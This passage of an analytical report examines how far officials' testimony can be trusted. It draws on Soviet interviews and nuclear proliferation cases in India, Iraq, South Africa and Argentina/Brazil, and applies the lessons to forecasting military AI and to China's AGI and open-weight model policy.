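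Faulty memory caused simpler errors. Kataev listed the MX, a large American missile, among the threats of the mid-1960s. When Hines told him that the program had begun in the 1970s, Kataev insisted that Soviet intelligence had reported the name possibly as early as 1963. The earlier date makes Soviet missiles of the late 1960s look like a response to the MX.

### Speaking after the state had collapsed

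Akhromeev's first interview, in March 1990, mostly covered introductions and recent events. Korobushin described Dead Hand to Hines a year after the Soviet Union had dissolved. By then, most of these men no longer worked for the state whose plans they were describing. Some were angry about how it had been run, and others were willing to help an American record what had happened.

The opportunity to interview these officials didn't last long. Akhromeev killed himself in August 1991, six months after his second interview. Three other retired officials who had agreed to talk died during the project, including Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff whom Ustinov had fired in 1984. Danilevich died in June 1995.

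Researchers studying military AI rarely have witnesses like these, because the officials who decide how much autonomy a weapon may have are still in their jobs. An interviewer who asked a Soviet general about limited nuclear strikes in 1975 would almost certainly have heard the official threat, as Hines did from Kataev even in 1993. A change of government can make officials more willing to talk, and a lawsuit can force the release of documents, as Anthropic's did, but neither removes as many reasons for silence as the end of a state does.

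Hines's interviews also began five years after the period he was studying ended. Interviews that late would be no use to someone who needs to know what a ministry will do with AI by 2030. His witnesses were willing and no longer had a state to defend, and he followed up for years, but he still couldn't establish whether the Soviet Union had deployed its best-known automatic weapon system. Interviews with serving officials about secret AI systems are unlikely to do better on such questions.

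Researchers can still prepare for such an opportunity. Hines could measure the American errors only because intelligence agencies had recorded, dated and kept their judgments. If forecasters now record what they think a government intends, what evidence they relied on and how sure they are, anyone who later interviews that government's officials can check which forecasters were right.

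## What do nuclear proliferation cases teach about official testimony?

Hines could find out which American analysts had misread Soviet intentions only after the Soviet state had collapsed and after several years of interviews. Researchers can get an answer much sooner in cases of nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. When a government tests a bomb, gives up its program or turns out not to have one, they can compare this with what its officials had said and what outsiders had concluded.

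The best-known proliferation cases became famous because someone was badly wrong. They can teach us how testimony fails, but not how often, since hardly anyone studies the governments that truthfully denied building a bomb and convinced everyone.

### India's manifesto and its reassurances

India announced three nuclear tests on May 11, 1998, and two more on May 13. American intelligence agencies had given no warning, although the BJP, the Hindu nationalist party that had just won the election, had committed in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons," meaning to bring them into the armed forces. Frontline (1998), an Indian magazine, pointed out a month before the tests that the party's 1996 manifesto contained the same commitment.

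The 1998 manifesto also promised India's first strategic defense review, which later let BJP leaders sound cautious without lying. In March, *After BJP Election Win, Leaders Soften Line on Nuclear Weapons* (Diamond, 1998) quoted a State Department official who thought there might be "nothing new" in Indian policy. The table compares what outsiders could see with what the new prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, was doing in secret, according to *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005).

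| Date in 1998 | What outsiders could see | What Vajpayee was doing in secret |
|---|---|---|
| March 18–20 | He says there is "no time-frame" for using the nuclear option, then takes office | He meets a senior nuclear scientist on his second day |
| March 28 | His coalition survives a confidence vote | The result meets the condition he had set for resuming tests |
| April 8–10 | He appoints three people to begin the strategic review | He decides to test |
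| April 14 | He reassures an American envoy | Scientists time their work to avoid American satellites |

On April 13, five days after the decision, a CIA paper on the new government barely mentioned nuclear weapons and suggested that no policy change was imminent. Richelson (2006) published it with other declassified records in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*.

The envoy was Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the United Nations. According to Fair, Vajpayee told him not to worry, and the home minister, L. K. Advani, said the party knew the difference between campaign rhetoric and governing. Karl Inderfurth, an assistant secretary of state who was on the trip, testified on May 13 that senior Indians had promised restraint "privately and publicly" and had said they would do nothing to surprise the United States. His testimony is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Crisis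 in South Asia* (1998).

Indian diplomats remember it differently. One who was then posted in Washington wrote in Open's *India* that nobody gave the Americans a direct answer, and that they took an enigmatic smile from Vajpayee as an assurance. India's ambassador, Naresh Chandra, later told an audience that he had managed without telling lies, according to ThePrint. The American officials whom Fair interviewed in 1999 insisted that the BJP had deliberately misled them. Each side had a reason to prefer its own version, which spared the Indians a charge of lying and the Americans a charge of gullibility. Inderfurth's version is probably the most reliable because he gave it to senators within a month of the meetings. The diplomat who wrote the *India* account got at least one detail wrong, since he placed the tests within days of Richardson's visit when they came 27 days later.

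Some of the Indians who passed on reassurances may have believed them. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) reported that apparently only a small circle of senior officials and ministers knew of the planning.

### Why Washington believed the reassurances

The CIA's director asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out why US intelligence agencies had missed India's nuclear tests. Jeremiah's main answer was that analysts and policymakers had assumed "that the BJP would behave as we behave." American politicians often drop campaign promises once in office, and sanctions for testing would cost India a great deal. He added that "nobody is required to tell us the truth," according to the transcript FAS published (1998). One official whom Fair interviewed a year after the tests still could not understand why India would "jeopardize all of this that we were promising."

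India's recent history also made restraint seem likely. According to Fair, India had come close to testing four times since 1982 and pulled back each time. Indira Gandhi gave scientists permission in 1982 or 1983 and withdrew it within 24 hours. P. V. Narasimha Rao authorized preparations in 1995 but was ambivalent about nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive. American diplomats who had seen satellite images pressed him to stop. I. K. Gujral turned the scientists down in 1997.

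The fourth retreat was Vajpayee's own, and it differed from the other three. He approved nuclear tests soon after he first became prime minister in 1996, but revoked the order because his government might lose a confidence vote, which it did after 12 days in office. Scientists had already put at least one nuclear explosive in a shaft, and American intelligence didn't notice. In 1998 he won the vote, so his reason for stopping was gone. His actions in 1996 were better evidence of what he would do in 1998 than the average of four prime ministers, and much better than what his colleagues told Richardson.

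Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, wrote to President Clinton on April 3 to warn that India was about to act. He was right, but Jeremiah remarked that Pakistan had been giving such warnings since about 1974. When a rival keeps repeating a warning, it is weak evidence that anything is about to happen, even if it turns out to be true.

Pakistan also offered assurances after India's tests. The Diplomat's *Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India* (2024) recounts that Sharif told Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, that he had not decided to test. Pakistan tested on May 28 and 30. Sharif may have been telling the truth when he spoke to Talbott. According to Best, American agencies had expected Pakistan's tests. This was probably because India's tests were a better guide to what Pakistan would do than anything Sharif could say.

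One State Department official told Fair that India's tests had been a "tactical, but not strategic" surprise. A careful reader of the manifestos could have forecast in March 1998 that India would probably test while the BJP was in power, but few Indians knew the date. Jeremiah and many of Fair's interviewees doubted that the United States could have stopped the tests even with a warning. Fair argues that with a warning the United States could at least have prepared an offer to Pakistan, which nobody had done. A forecast can therefore be useful even if it can't change the decision it predicts.

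### Iraq's true denials

Indian officials hid a plan, but Iraqi officials spent years truthfully denying that they had banned weapons, and the American government didn't believe them. Iraq secretly destroyed the weapons in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programs soon afterward, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center announcement of a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. Because inspectors hadn't watched the destruction, Iraq later had trouble proving it.

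Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran Iraq's weapons programs before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. He told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons on his orders. In 2002 and 2003, American officials cited his defection as proof of how much Iraq had concealed, but they left out his statement that the weapons had been destroyed.

The other insider was an engineer whom American intelligence called Curveball. He said he had worked at a plant that made mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003 as fact, although some intelligence officers doubted the source. In 2011 Curveball admitted that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam.

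Kamel's testimony was better than Curveball's by almost any test. Kamel had been in charge, and he told his questioners something that surprised them and made his own defection less valuable. Curveball was a junior employee who confirmed what most of his listeners already believed. The Americans still had reason to be wary of Kamel, who had spent years deceiving inspectors.

After the invasion, American interrogators could question the officials directly. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons, found no stockpiles. Its 2004 report concluded that Saddam had meant to revive his weapons programs once the United Nations lifted its sanctions. The group found no written plan and relied heavily on aides who had inferred his aims from occasional remarks. Amir al-Saadi, the regime's liaison with the inspectors, had been right that the weapons no longer existed, though Washington had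 dismissed him as a liar.

Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried more about showing weakness to Iran than about how the United States would react if he refused inspections. By this account, he deliberately left some doubt about his weapons. But prisoners have many reasons to shape their stories, and a clever bluff would make him look better than a confused policy.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, puts much more weight on confusion within the Iraqi government. Because Iraq had cheated in the past, its leaders had no good option. Revealing more about the old programs would show that they had lied, and the sanctions would probably stay, but the sanctions would also stay if they kept denying. Leaders also had trouble controlling their subordinates, who knew more than they did and had different interests. Even after Saddam ordered full cooperation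 in August 1995, officials went on behaving as if they had something to hide. In a talk at the University of Oxford, she used new primary sources to describe officials arguing with each other over what to disclose and what to deny. These records are better evidence than the prisoners' accounts because the officials were talking to each other and not to an interrogator.

Her account implies that analysts misjudged how Iraq would behave if it had no banned weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst in 2002 thinks there is an 80% chance that Iraq has banned weapons, and that if it does, it would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time. If the analyst thinks Iraq would obstruct them only 10% of the time without weapons, obstruction raises the estimate to about 97%. If frightened and confused officials would obstruct them 60% of the time even without weapons, the estimate should rise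 only to about 86%.

It is unclear whether believing Iraq's denials would have prevented the war. In *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq*, Stieb (2023) divides historians into two schools. One thinks the Bush administration invaded mainly because it feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and the other thinks it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, the most influential officials may not have cared much whether Saddam was telling the truth.

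### South Africa's conflicting accounts

South African officials falsely denied in the 1970s that their country was developing nuclear explosives, and when they confessed in the 1990s, their mostly true account met with nearly as much suspicion. In August 1977, after a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, President Carter announced that South Africa had assured him that it had no nuclear explosives and did not intend to develop any. Two months later, while South African scientists were working on a device, Prime Minister John Vorster said he was not aware of having made any such promise.

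On March 24, 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs. International inspectors checked the records of how much weapons-grade uranium the country had produced and found them consistent with his account. According to *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011), American intelligence agencies still remained suspicious long after the inspections ended.

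The participants disagree about when South Africa first intended to build weapons. De Klerk said the government decided in 1974 to develop a limited deterrent. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, wrote that the 1974 decision covered only explosives for peaceful uses such as mining, and that the purpose became military in 1977 or 1978. In Stumpf's version, the bomb looks like a response to the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola in 1975. But in a March 1975 memo, declassified decades later, a general considered the advantages of nuclear-armed missiles, so at least part of the armed forces was interested before the Cubans came. The memo doesn't show that the government had decided to build weapons, and both men may be honestly describing what they understood the 1974 decision to mean.

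De Klerk also said that South Africa had never acquired nuclear weapons technology or materials from another country. But records of a secret trial in the 1980s describe a delivery of 30 grams of tritium from Israel in the late 1970s. Tritium is a gas that can boost the power of a nuclear bomb. De Klerk may not have known about the delivery, or he may have meant only the six bombs, which didn't use tritium. Researchers will have trouble finding out which, because the government destroyed the blueprints and many of the policy papers before he made his announcement.

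### Putting former officials and documents in one room

Officials who are interviewed separately can each keep to their own version of events. Critical oral history is designed to prevent this. Former decision makers, often from opposing sides, meet with historians after reading declassified documents, and the historians can challenge a recollection on the spot.

James Blight and Janet Lang developed the method in a series of conferences on the Cuban missile crisis. In Havana in 1992, the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov surprised the Americans by revealing that Soviet forces in Cuba had had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. He was right about the weapons. He also said the Soviet commander there had been free to use them without asking Moscow, but a cable sent on October 22, 1962, the day President Kennedy made the crisis public, forbade it. An official who is right about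 which weapons were present can still be wrong about who was allowed to fire them, and the question of who is allowed to fire matters more to a forecaster concerned with autonomous weapons.

Argentina and Brazil were an obvious case for the same treatment. Both had military governments in the 1970s, refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built uranium enrichment plants that no international inspector visited. The two countries set up a joint inspection agency in 1991 and neither built a bomb, although many outsiders had expected a nuclear arms race.

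In March 2012, former diplomats and nuclear officials from Argentina and Brazil met with historians in Rio de Janeiro, with declassified documents at hand. Rodrigo Mallea, Matias Spektor and Nicholas Wheeler published the transcript in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (2015). The participants remembered much less fear of each other than outsiders had assumed. They also said the cooperation began under the military governments, before the civilian presidents who usually get the credit took office.

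The record supports them on the second point. The military presidents of Argentina and Brazil signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. In November 1983, Argentina's last military president privately told his Brazilian counterpart that Argentina could enrich uranium, shortly before Argentina announced it. A government that saw Brazil as a nuclear enemy would have had little reason to do so.

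Having both sides present makes it harder for anyone to exaggerate how trusting they were, because someone on the other side would remember being distrusted. But both sides may want to tell the same success story. The diplomats who built the cooperation were also more likely to attend, and less likely to know what their armed forces were doing in secret. In 1986 a newspaper revealed that Brazil's air force had dug a deep shaft that looked suitable for a nuclear test. In 2005 José Luiz Santana, a former head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, said the military had been preparing a test explosion when a new president, Fernando Collor, took office in 1990. Collor publicly sealed the shaft that year. A Brazilian diplomat and a Brazilian air force officer interviewed in 1988 might therefore have given quite different accounts of what Brazil intended without either of them lying.

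A larger project collected accounts from only one side. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington nonprofit, spent two years on eight cases: India, Pakistan, Israel, Taiwan, South Korea, Libya, and rocket programs in Argentina and South Africa. Sokolski, the center's director, explains in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* that an academic historian first wrote an account of each case from open sources. Former officials directly involved in the case then criticized the account, and private interviews filled the remaining gaps. More than 50 policymakers, intelligence officers and academics took part.

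One advantage of drafting from open sources before interviewing is that an official who corrects the draft has to say which sentence is wrong, and the historian can then ask for the evidence. The drawback is that the draft shapes the interview, so an event that left no trace in open sources may never come up.

The project concluded that the United States rarely failed to act for lack of timely intelligence. Policymakers often knew what another state was doing but had other priorities. American intelligence agencies understood Pakistan's progress well and had considerable evidence that Israel had repeatedly deceived American inspectors. The same government moved fast when the political setting was different. In the 1970s Congress discovered that India had used American heavy water to make its first bomb, despite State Department denials. Soon afterward, when evidence emerged that South Korea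 wanted nuclear weapons, the White House almost immediately pressed it to stop.

The finding suits the intelligence officers who took part, since it puts most of the blame on others, and it suits the center, which exists to make nonproliferation a higher priority. But policymakers were also in the room and could object, which makes the finding more credible. When Sokolski described the work in the CIA's journal in 2019, readers couldn't check most of it because six of the eight histories were still in security review.

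Sokolski also complains that political scientists dismiss first-hand accounts as anecdotes and prefer to cite each other. A former editor of *International Security* told the project that releasing more documents makes oral history more necessary, because only the people who wrote or used a document can explain it. South Africa's 1974 decision is a good example, since the argument is about what it meant to the people who made it.

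### Sixty years of predictions

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four at the time, and by 1975 there were five acknowledged ones. There were at most seven, counting Israel, which had an undeclared arsenal, and India, which had exploded a device it called peaceful.

Kennedy made his forecast conditional with the words "unless we are successful." Later forecasters mostly overestimated proliferation too, with less excuse. Moeed Yusuf reviewed six decades of predictions by governments and scholars in *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) and found that nuclear weapons had consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected. In the same year, Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan warned in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* that statistical models would not easily fix the problem.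 Very few states have sought the bomb, scholars disagree about when some programs began, and the models tend to leave out leaders' beliefs, which are hard to measure.

Pelopidas argues that the experts share a distorted picture of history. The word "proliferation" comes from biology, where it describes cells multiplying by themselves, so it makes the spread of weapons sound automatic. Experts therefore remember the states that unexpectedly built a bomb and forget those that unexpectedly stopped. Even on the most pessimistic count, only 39 states, about a fifth of UN members, had ever engaged in nuclear activities that could have led to weapons. Of these, 28 had given up and 10 had acquired nuclear weapons. When inspectors found nothing in Iraq in 2003, many experts first suggested that Saddam had moved the weapons to Syria or buried them.

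The figure of 28 slightly overstates restraint. The count of 39 includes states that hadn't decided to pursue a bomb, and a government that explored the option for a few years didn't give up very much. But Pelopidas has good grounds for saying that forecasters who treated interest as intention, and intention as success, predicted far too many nuclear states.

The strongest reply is that the warnings worked. Kennedy's fears helped bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Nicholas Miller argued in *Nuclear Dominoes: A Self-Defeating Prophecy?* (2014) that states did face pressure to follow a rival's nuclear test with their own, and that American policy did much to stop them. Sokolski credits early American action with good results in Taiwan. On this view, a forecast can be a sensible estimate of what would happen without intervention and still turn out wrong.

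Counting nuclear states can't show how much of other states' restraint was due to American pressure, but testimony from the leaders who held back can help. Fair concludes that American pressure would have been unnecessary in India in 1997, because Gujral already thought testing would hurt India's standing. In 1995 it probably made more difference, though Rao's ambivalence makes it hard to say how much.

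In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans analyzed the speeches of leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India. He concluded that few leaders really want the bomb, and that those who do tend to combine fear of a particular enemy with great pride in their own nation. India's Vajpayee fits this description well, and Hymans found that Argentina's military rulers did not. If Hymans is right, a forecaster would learn more from a leader's past speeches than from interviews with many officials.

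Fair suggests that a government without the BJP might also have tested, because by the late 1990s many Indian scientists and officials thought a treaty banning tests would soon end their chance to do so. Such a test would have been evidence against Hymans's theory. Nobody can find out whether India would have tested without the BJP, and so few leaders have ever chosen the bomb that a pattern in their speeches could be partly luck.

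In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans turned to states' capability to build nuclear weapons. Successful programs took about seven years on average if they began before 1970 and about seventeen if they began later, and most of the later programs failed. He blames leaders who bullied their scientists or replaced them with loyalists. Pakistan and North Korea succeeded anyway, so a determined government can sometimes make up for bad management.

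### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the specialized plants that make them leave records and residues. Inspectors could check de Klerk's confession against this evidence. AI has no equivalent material, since the same chips can run a targeting model or a hospital's scheduling software.

Outsiders can also usually detect a nuclear test, though they may miss the preparations. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, the State Department's intelligence bureau predicted in 1972 that India could prepare an underground test without the United States noticing, and two years later India did. But once the bomb had gone off, nobody disputed that India could build one, and Richardson's delegation knew within a month how reliable the reassurances had been. By contrast,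 analysts can't agree whether Russia has used fully autonomous weapons in Ukraine, because the answer depends on software inside drones and on what their operators were doing. Interviewers may therefore never learn whether some officials told them the truth about AI.

The lack of a threshold also makes it harder to write forecasting questions about AI. "Will India test a nuclear device by 2000?" has a clear answer, but "Will a state use autonomous weapons?" doesn't, because militaries can reduce human control a little at a time. Forecasters have to ask about something an outsider could observe, such as whether a government will publish a rule that lets a weapon choose human targets without approval. The BJP's manifesto was helpful because it named a specific thing the party would do. Few governments have promised anything as definite about AI.

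Most states never tried to get nuclear weapons, but almost any armed force can buy AI from a company. The low success rate of nuclear programs is therefore a poor guide to how many militaries will get AI. A ministry that bullies its scientists can still license a working model, though it may have trouble fitting the model to its weapons. Forecasters who expect slow spread because Kennedy overestimated nuclear proliferation could underestimate how fast AI will spread.

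Giving up a military AI capability is also easier to reverse and harder to prove than giving up nuclear or chemical weapons. South Africa would have needed years to rebuild the arsenal it dismantled, so what inspectors learned from seeing the dismantled parts would stay true for years. A government that removed the autonomous mode from its drones could restore it with a software update. Iraq had trouble proving that it had destroyed tons of chemical weapons, even though such weapons leave traces in the ground. A government that had deleted software would find it even harder to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

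## What can outsiders learn about China's aims for AI?

Foreign researchers can rarely interview serving Chinese officials freely, and China's anti-espionage law has made it risky even to discuss published doctrine. Most of what outsiders believe about China's aims for AI therefore comes from texts that Chinese specialists wrote for each other, and from the few people who are allowed and willing to meet foreigners.

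### Who the substitutes are meant for

Officers, defense engineers and academics write journal articles mainly for other Chinese specialists, including people who might promote or fund them. The leadership usually addresses the troops through PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the armed forces. Books from the military's own universities are closer to doctrine. Mayer (2025) argues in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that *Science of Military Strategy 2020*, from China's National Defense University, established "intelligentized" warfare, fought with AI, autonomy and big data, as the main model of future war. But Bresnick (2024) noted in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA had issued no official guidance on how it would fight such a war and was deliberately vague about the term.

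People who talk to foreigners have purposes besides informing them. Chinese experts at a Track II dialogue probably expect their remarks to reach Washington, and their own institutions may ask for an account of the meeting. Company founders talk to journalists partly to attract investors, staff and customers.

Conversations at conferences can also turn into lobbying. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what they heard at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Graylin most often heard requests for Washington to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists. Several people also argued that American chip limits make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power do less testing. This may be true, but people who only wanted more chips would make the same argument.

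Graylin and Triolo came away from the same conference with different impressions of AI safety in China. Graylin, who spoke to people close to the regulators, reported that "safety" there still mostly means controlling information, and that laboratories pay little attention to the danger of losing control of AI. Triolo, who spent time with safety researchers and institutes, thought this was beginning to change and called Xi Jinping's remarks on AI safety groundbreaking. Both could be accurate about the people they met.

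### What Chinese specialists wrote about military AI

Bresnick, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, read 130 journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Twenty of the 59 came from the PLA and its academies, 16 from defense industry engineers and researchers, and 12 from academics at civilian universities. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. Since openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counted a recommendation to develop something as a sign that China lacked it. This method is sensible but probably overstates the gaps, because militaries also ask for more of what they already have.

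Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead. They complained that China had little combat data for training intelligent weapons because it had not fought a war in over four decades, that its sensors were weak, that it lacked common technical standards, and that an autonomous weapon could not be tested in every situation it might meet. Many distrusted the technology, worrying that systems nobody could explain or predict might start or escalate a war, or attack civilians or their own side.

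These articles are now mostly of historical interest because they predate the general use of language models, and nearly all of them predate the American chip controls of October 2022. Bresnick also did not claim that they had any influence inside the PLA.

The RAND study by Wang and colleagues, cited earlier, found that PLA Daily ran one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen kill chains between January 2024 and July 2025. The writers worked at places ranging from an air defense brigade to the National Defense University. Many still worried about data, especially for underwater operations and air combat, and doubted that officers knew how to use AI. One group proposed temporarily posting PLA personnel to major national construction projects to learn to work with it. Others feared hidden backdoors, faked signals, and "information cocoons" in which commanders overlook whatever the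 software doesn't show them.

The method's main weakness, as the researchers acknowledge, is that journal articles may not reflect what units do. To compensate, they added public cases, such as the Information Support Force that the PLA created in April 2024 and the unmanned systems it showed at a parade in September 2025. Much of the news about these cases came from state media, though, so they are not a very independent check.

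Many of the writers Bresnick studied feared losing control of AI or escalating a war, while Wang and colleagues found little attention to either risk. This difference matters to forecasters of autonomous weapons. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a Japanese colonel, drew on about 370 military theory articles that PLA Daily published in 2023 and reported that the PLA acknowledged both dangers.

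PLA authors may have lost interest after 2023, but the difference could also come from how the researchers chose their articles. Bresnick included civilian academics and searched for articles that paired AI with words such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability," which people who study escalation tend to use. Wang and colleagues looked at publications connected with the PLA. They also found no articles on making military AI politically reliable, and suggested that the PLA may take this for granted. Articles on losing control could also be missing because the subject is too sensitive to publish on, or because they are in other journals.

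### Candor, money or a set form

American officials have tended to believe the PLA's complaints about itself. The Pentagon judged in its annual report to Congress that these complaints "represent genuine anxieties" about readiness for combat (Taipei Times, 2023). Blasko (2019), in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts*, also drew on a large body of evidence in official military and party media. But an officer might complain for other reasons, such as to win funding or because everyone is repeating an approved phrase.

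In his testimony to a congressional commission, Blasko separated specific criticisms of individual units from general assessments, which the PLA condenses into slogans. One slogan, the "five incapables," refers to officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Some slogans last for years and appear hundreds of times, so the repetition is easy to spot.

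A slogan can still be valuable evidence of what the leadership thinks. Blasko thinks senior leaders probably agree on these assessments after their staffs have worked on them, and the chairmen of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, use the slogans in public. A forecaster should count each slogan only once.

A wish for money is harder to separate from candor, because people often ask for money to fix real problems. One author in Bresnick's study was vice chairman of a trade association for sensor makers. He wrote that Chinese sensors were much worse than the best foreign ones, that foreign technology would become "impossible" to obtain, and that the government should therefore fund companies like those he represented. He was probably right about the quality, which customers can check, but he had an interest in making the outlook sound bleak.

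Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complained, more believably, that some military data exists only on paper and hardly anyone digitizes it. They may also have been asking for money, but they seem unlikely to have invented such an odd detail.

Officials could also encourage such articles to make China look weak to foreigners. Bresnick thought deliberate deception unlikely because the authors were writing for other Chinese specialists. That argument has been weaker since 2023, when Beijing restricted foreigners' access to Chinese databases, showing that it knew they were reading. Dong, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that foreign reports of PLA weakness might ease neighbors' fear of China, but called this an unintended benefit.

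Chinese military writers probably believe most of what they write about weaknesses, though they may exaggerate how serious some are. The complaints continue in the official press. Geopolitical Futures' *China's Military Self-Critique* describes an unusually candid PLA Daily article that found "profound deficiencies" in how the services fight together, amid praise for Xi's modernization.

These complaints can help forecasters predict what the PLA will try to fix, and the Pentagon expected them to speed up modernization. Some of the writers Bresnick studied called the underwater sensors of 2020–22 inadequate, and in 2023 and 2024 the PLA asked suppliers for software to recognize submarines from sonar data. An officer who complains about the lack of data for training intelligent weapons evidently wants such weapons. But like the PLA's procurement requests, these complaints seldom show whether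 a person will have to approve each attack.

### Is China racing to build AGI?

People who say China is racing to AGI usually mean that its leaders think AI could match people at most mental work within years, and that they are concentrating resources on getting there before the United States. OpenAI, for example, has claimed that China is determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Early in 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk set out the arguments as an imagined debate between a believer and a skeptic. It judged the skeptic's case stronger, especially about the government.

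Much of the dispute over official plans is about the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. The Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, stressed its development in spring 2023. A couple of months later an article in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, explained the phrase as AI that can do many tasks rather than one. The industry ministry made it a funding priority alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects the ministry described were to set up data centers with 1,024 chips, about 1% of the number in clusters American companies were building by early 2025.

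Some local governments, including Beijing's, announced AGI initiatives, but these mostly concerned uses such as health care, city management and self-driving cars. The best official evidence that China's leaders took AGI seriously was a February 2025 article by Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. His article shows that someone with access to Xi took the idea seriously, but not that Xi agreed.

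Spending is also an ambiguous sign of China's aims. In early 2025 Alibaba promised about $52 billion over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, or roughly $17.5 billion a year, which was less than a quarter of what Amazon invested in 2024. The Bank of China announced about $28 billion a year for AI, but the money also covered robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. Stargate, an American project to build data centers, planned to spend $100 billion a year.

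Low spending could reflect American export controls rather than a lack of interest, since a country that can't buy the best chips may spend less than it would like. The skeptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across many small clusters, a lot of them underused. On this view, a government that believed AGI was close would have concentrated them. This argument is better than the comparison of budgets because it is about what China did with the chips it had. But the chips had many owners, and moving them would have been slow even with strong political support.

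Reports from dialogues provide little evidence. An unnamed reader who had attended AI Track II meetings commented under ChinaTalk's article that the meetings seemed to include more skeptics than believers. Other readers can't tell how many meetings this covers, or whether believers kept quiet in front of foreigners. A year later, Graylin and colleagues reported that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

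That definition is close to what most Americans mean by AGI, so the laboratories are pursuing much the same goal as their American rivals, even if they describe it less dramatically.

### Whose goal is AGI?

Several Chinese companies say they aim to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it his company's ultimate goal. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, however, said that the best AI was still far from AGI. Founders have commercial reasons to say they are pursuing AGI, but the claim is more convincing when the speaker pays for the work, as Liang did when his investment firm funded DeepSeek without outside investors.

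It is much less clear that the state shares this goal. In early 2025 Liang met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The government's annual work report promoted using large models widely in products such as phones and computers, which would have disappointed Liang if he was hoping for official support for AGI. In 2023 Beijing had also made Baidu wait months for permission to release its chatbot to the public, which it might not have done if it were in a hurry to reach AGI.

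The line between the state and the companies has blurred since then. According to Graylin, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, and its valuation depends partly on the expectation that the state will support it. The state's stake does not show that Beijing shares DeepSeek's goal. Central and local governments are seeking stakes in many start-ups, and a government that cared only about jobs, prestige and exports would also want a share of a national champion.

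Beijing may also be racing for something narrower than AGI, such as better hacking tools. Chinese officials are deeply worried that Washington could use Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work, against China, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Zhou Hongyi, who founded a Chinese cybersecurity firm, has said that China needs its own Mythos. A race for hacking tools needs many of the same chips, researchers and secrecy as a race to AGI, so outsiders could easily mistake one for the other.

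### What laboratory leaders and reporters said about open models

The World AI Conference opened in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, amid debate over whether Beijing would stop Chinese companies from releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The laboratory leaders Graylin met said the government was not pressing them to close their models, and they described Alibaba's more closed approach to some models as a business decision.

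Press reports gave a different impression. Nine days before the conference opened, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report on meetings that the commerce ministry had led over the previous month, attended by Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Three people familiar with the talks said that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open. They said the scope was undecided and might cover only future models, and Reuters could not tell when, or whether, any limits would take effect. On the same day, Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reported analysts' warnings that the rules might soon change. According to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), the Financial Times reported four days after the opening that regulators were still consulting companies on tighter export controls.

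Xi's speech at the conference could support either side. Some observers thought his one-line call to encourage open source had settled the matter. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that Xi's next theme was security and control, and concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

Graylin offered three explanations for the conflict. The laboratories might not know what officials were planning, officials might disagree among themselves, or the planned limits might be narrower than a general order to close models. A less charitable explanation is that some laboratory leaders knew more than they could tell an American visitor. They also had customers to reassure, since Graylin found that a growing share of the laboratories' revenue came from abroad.

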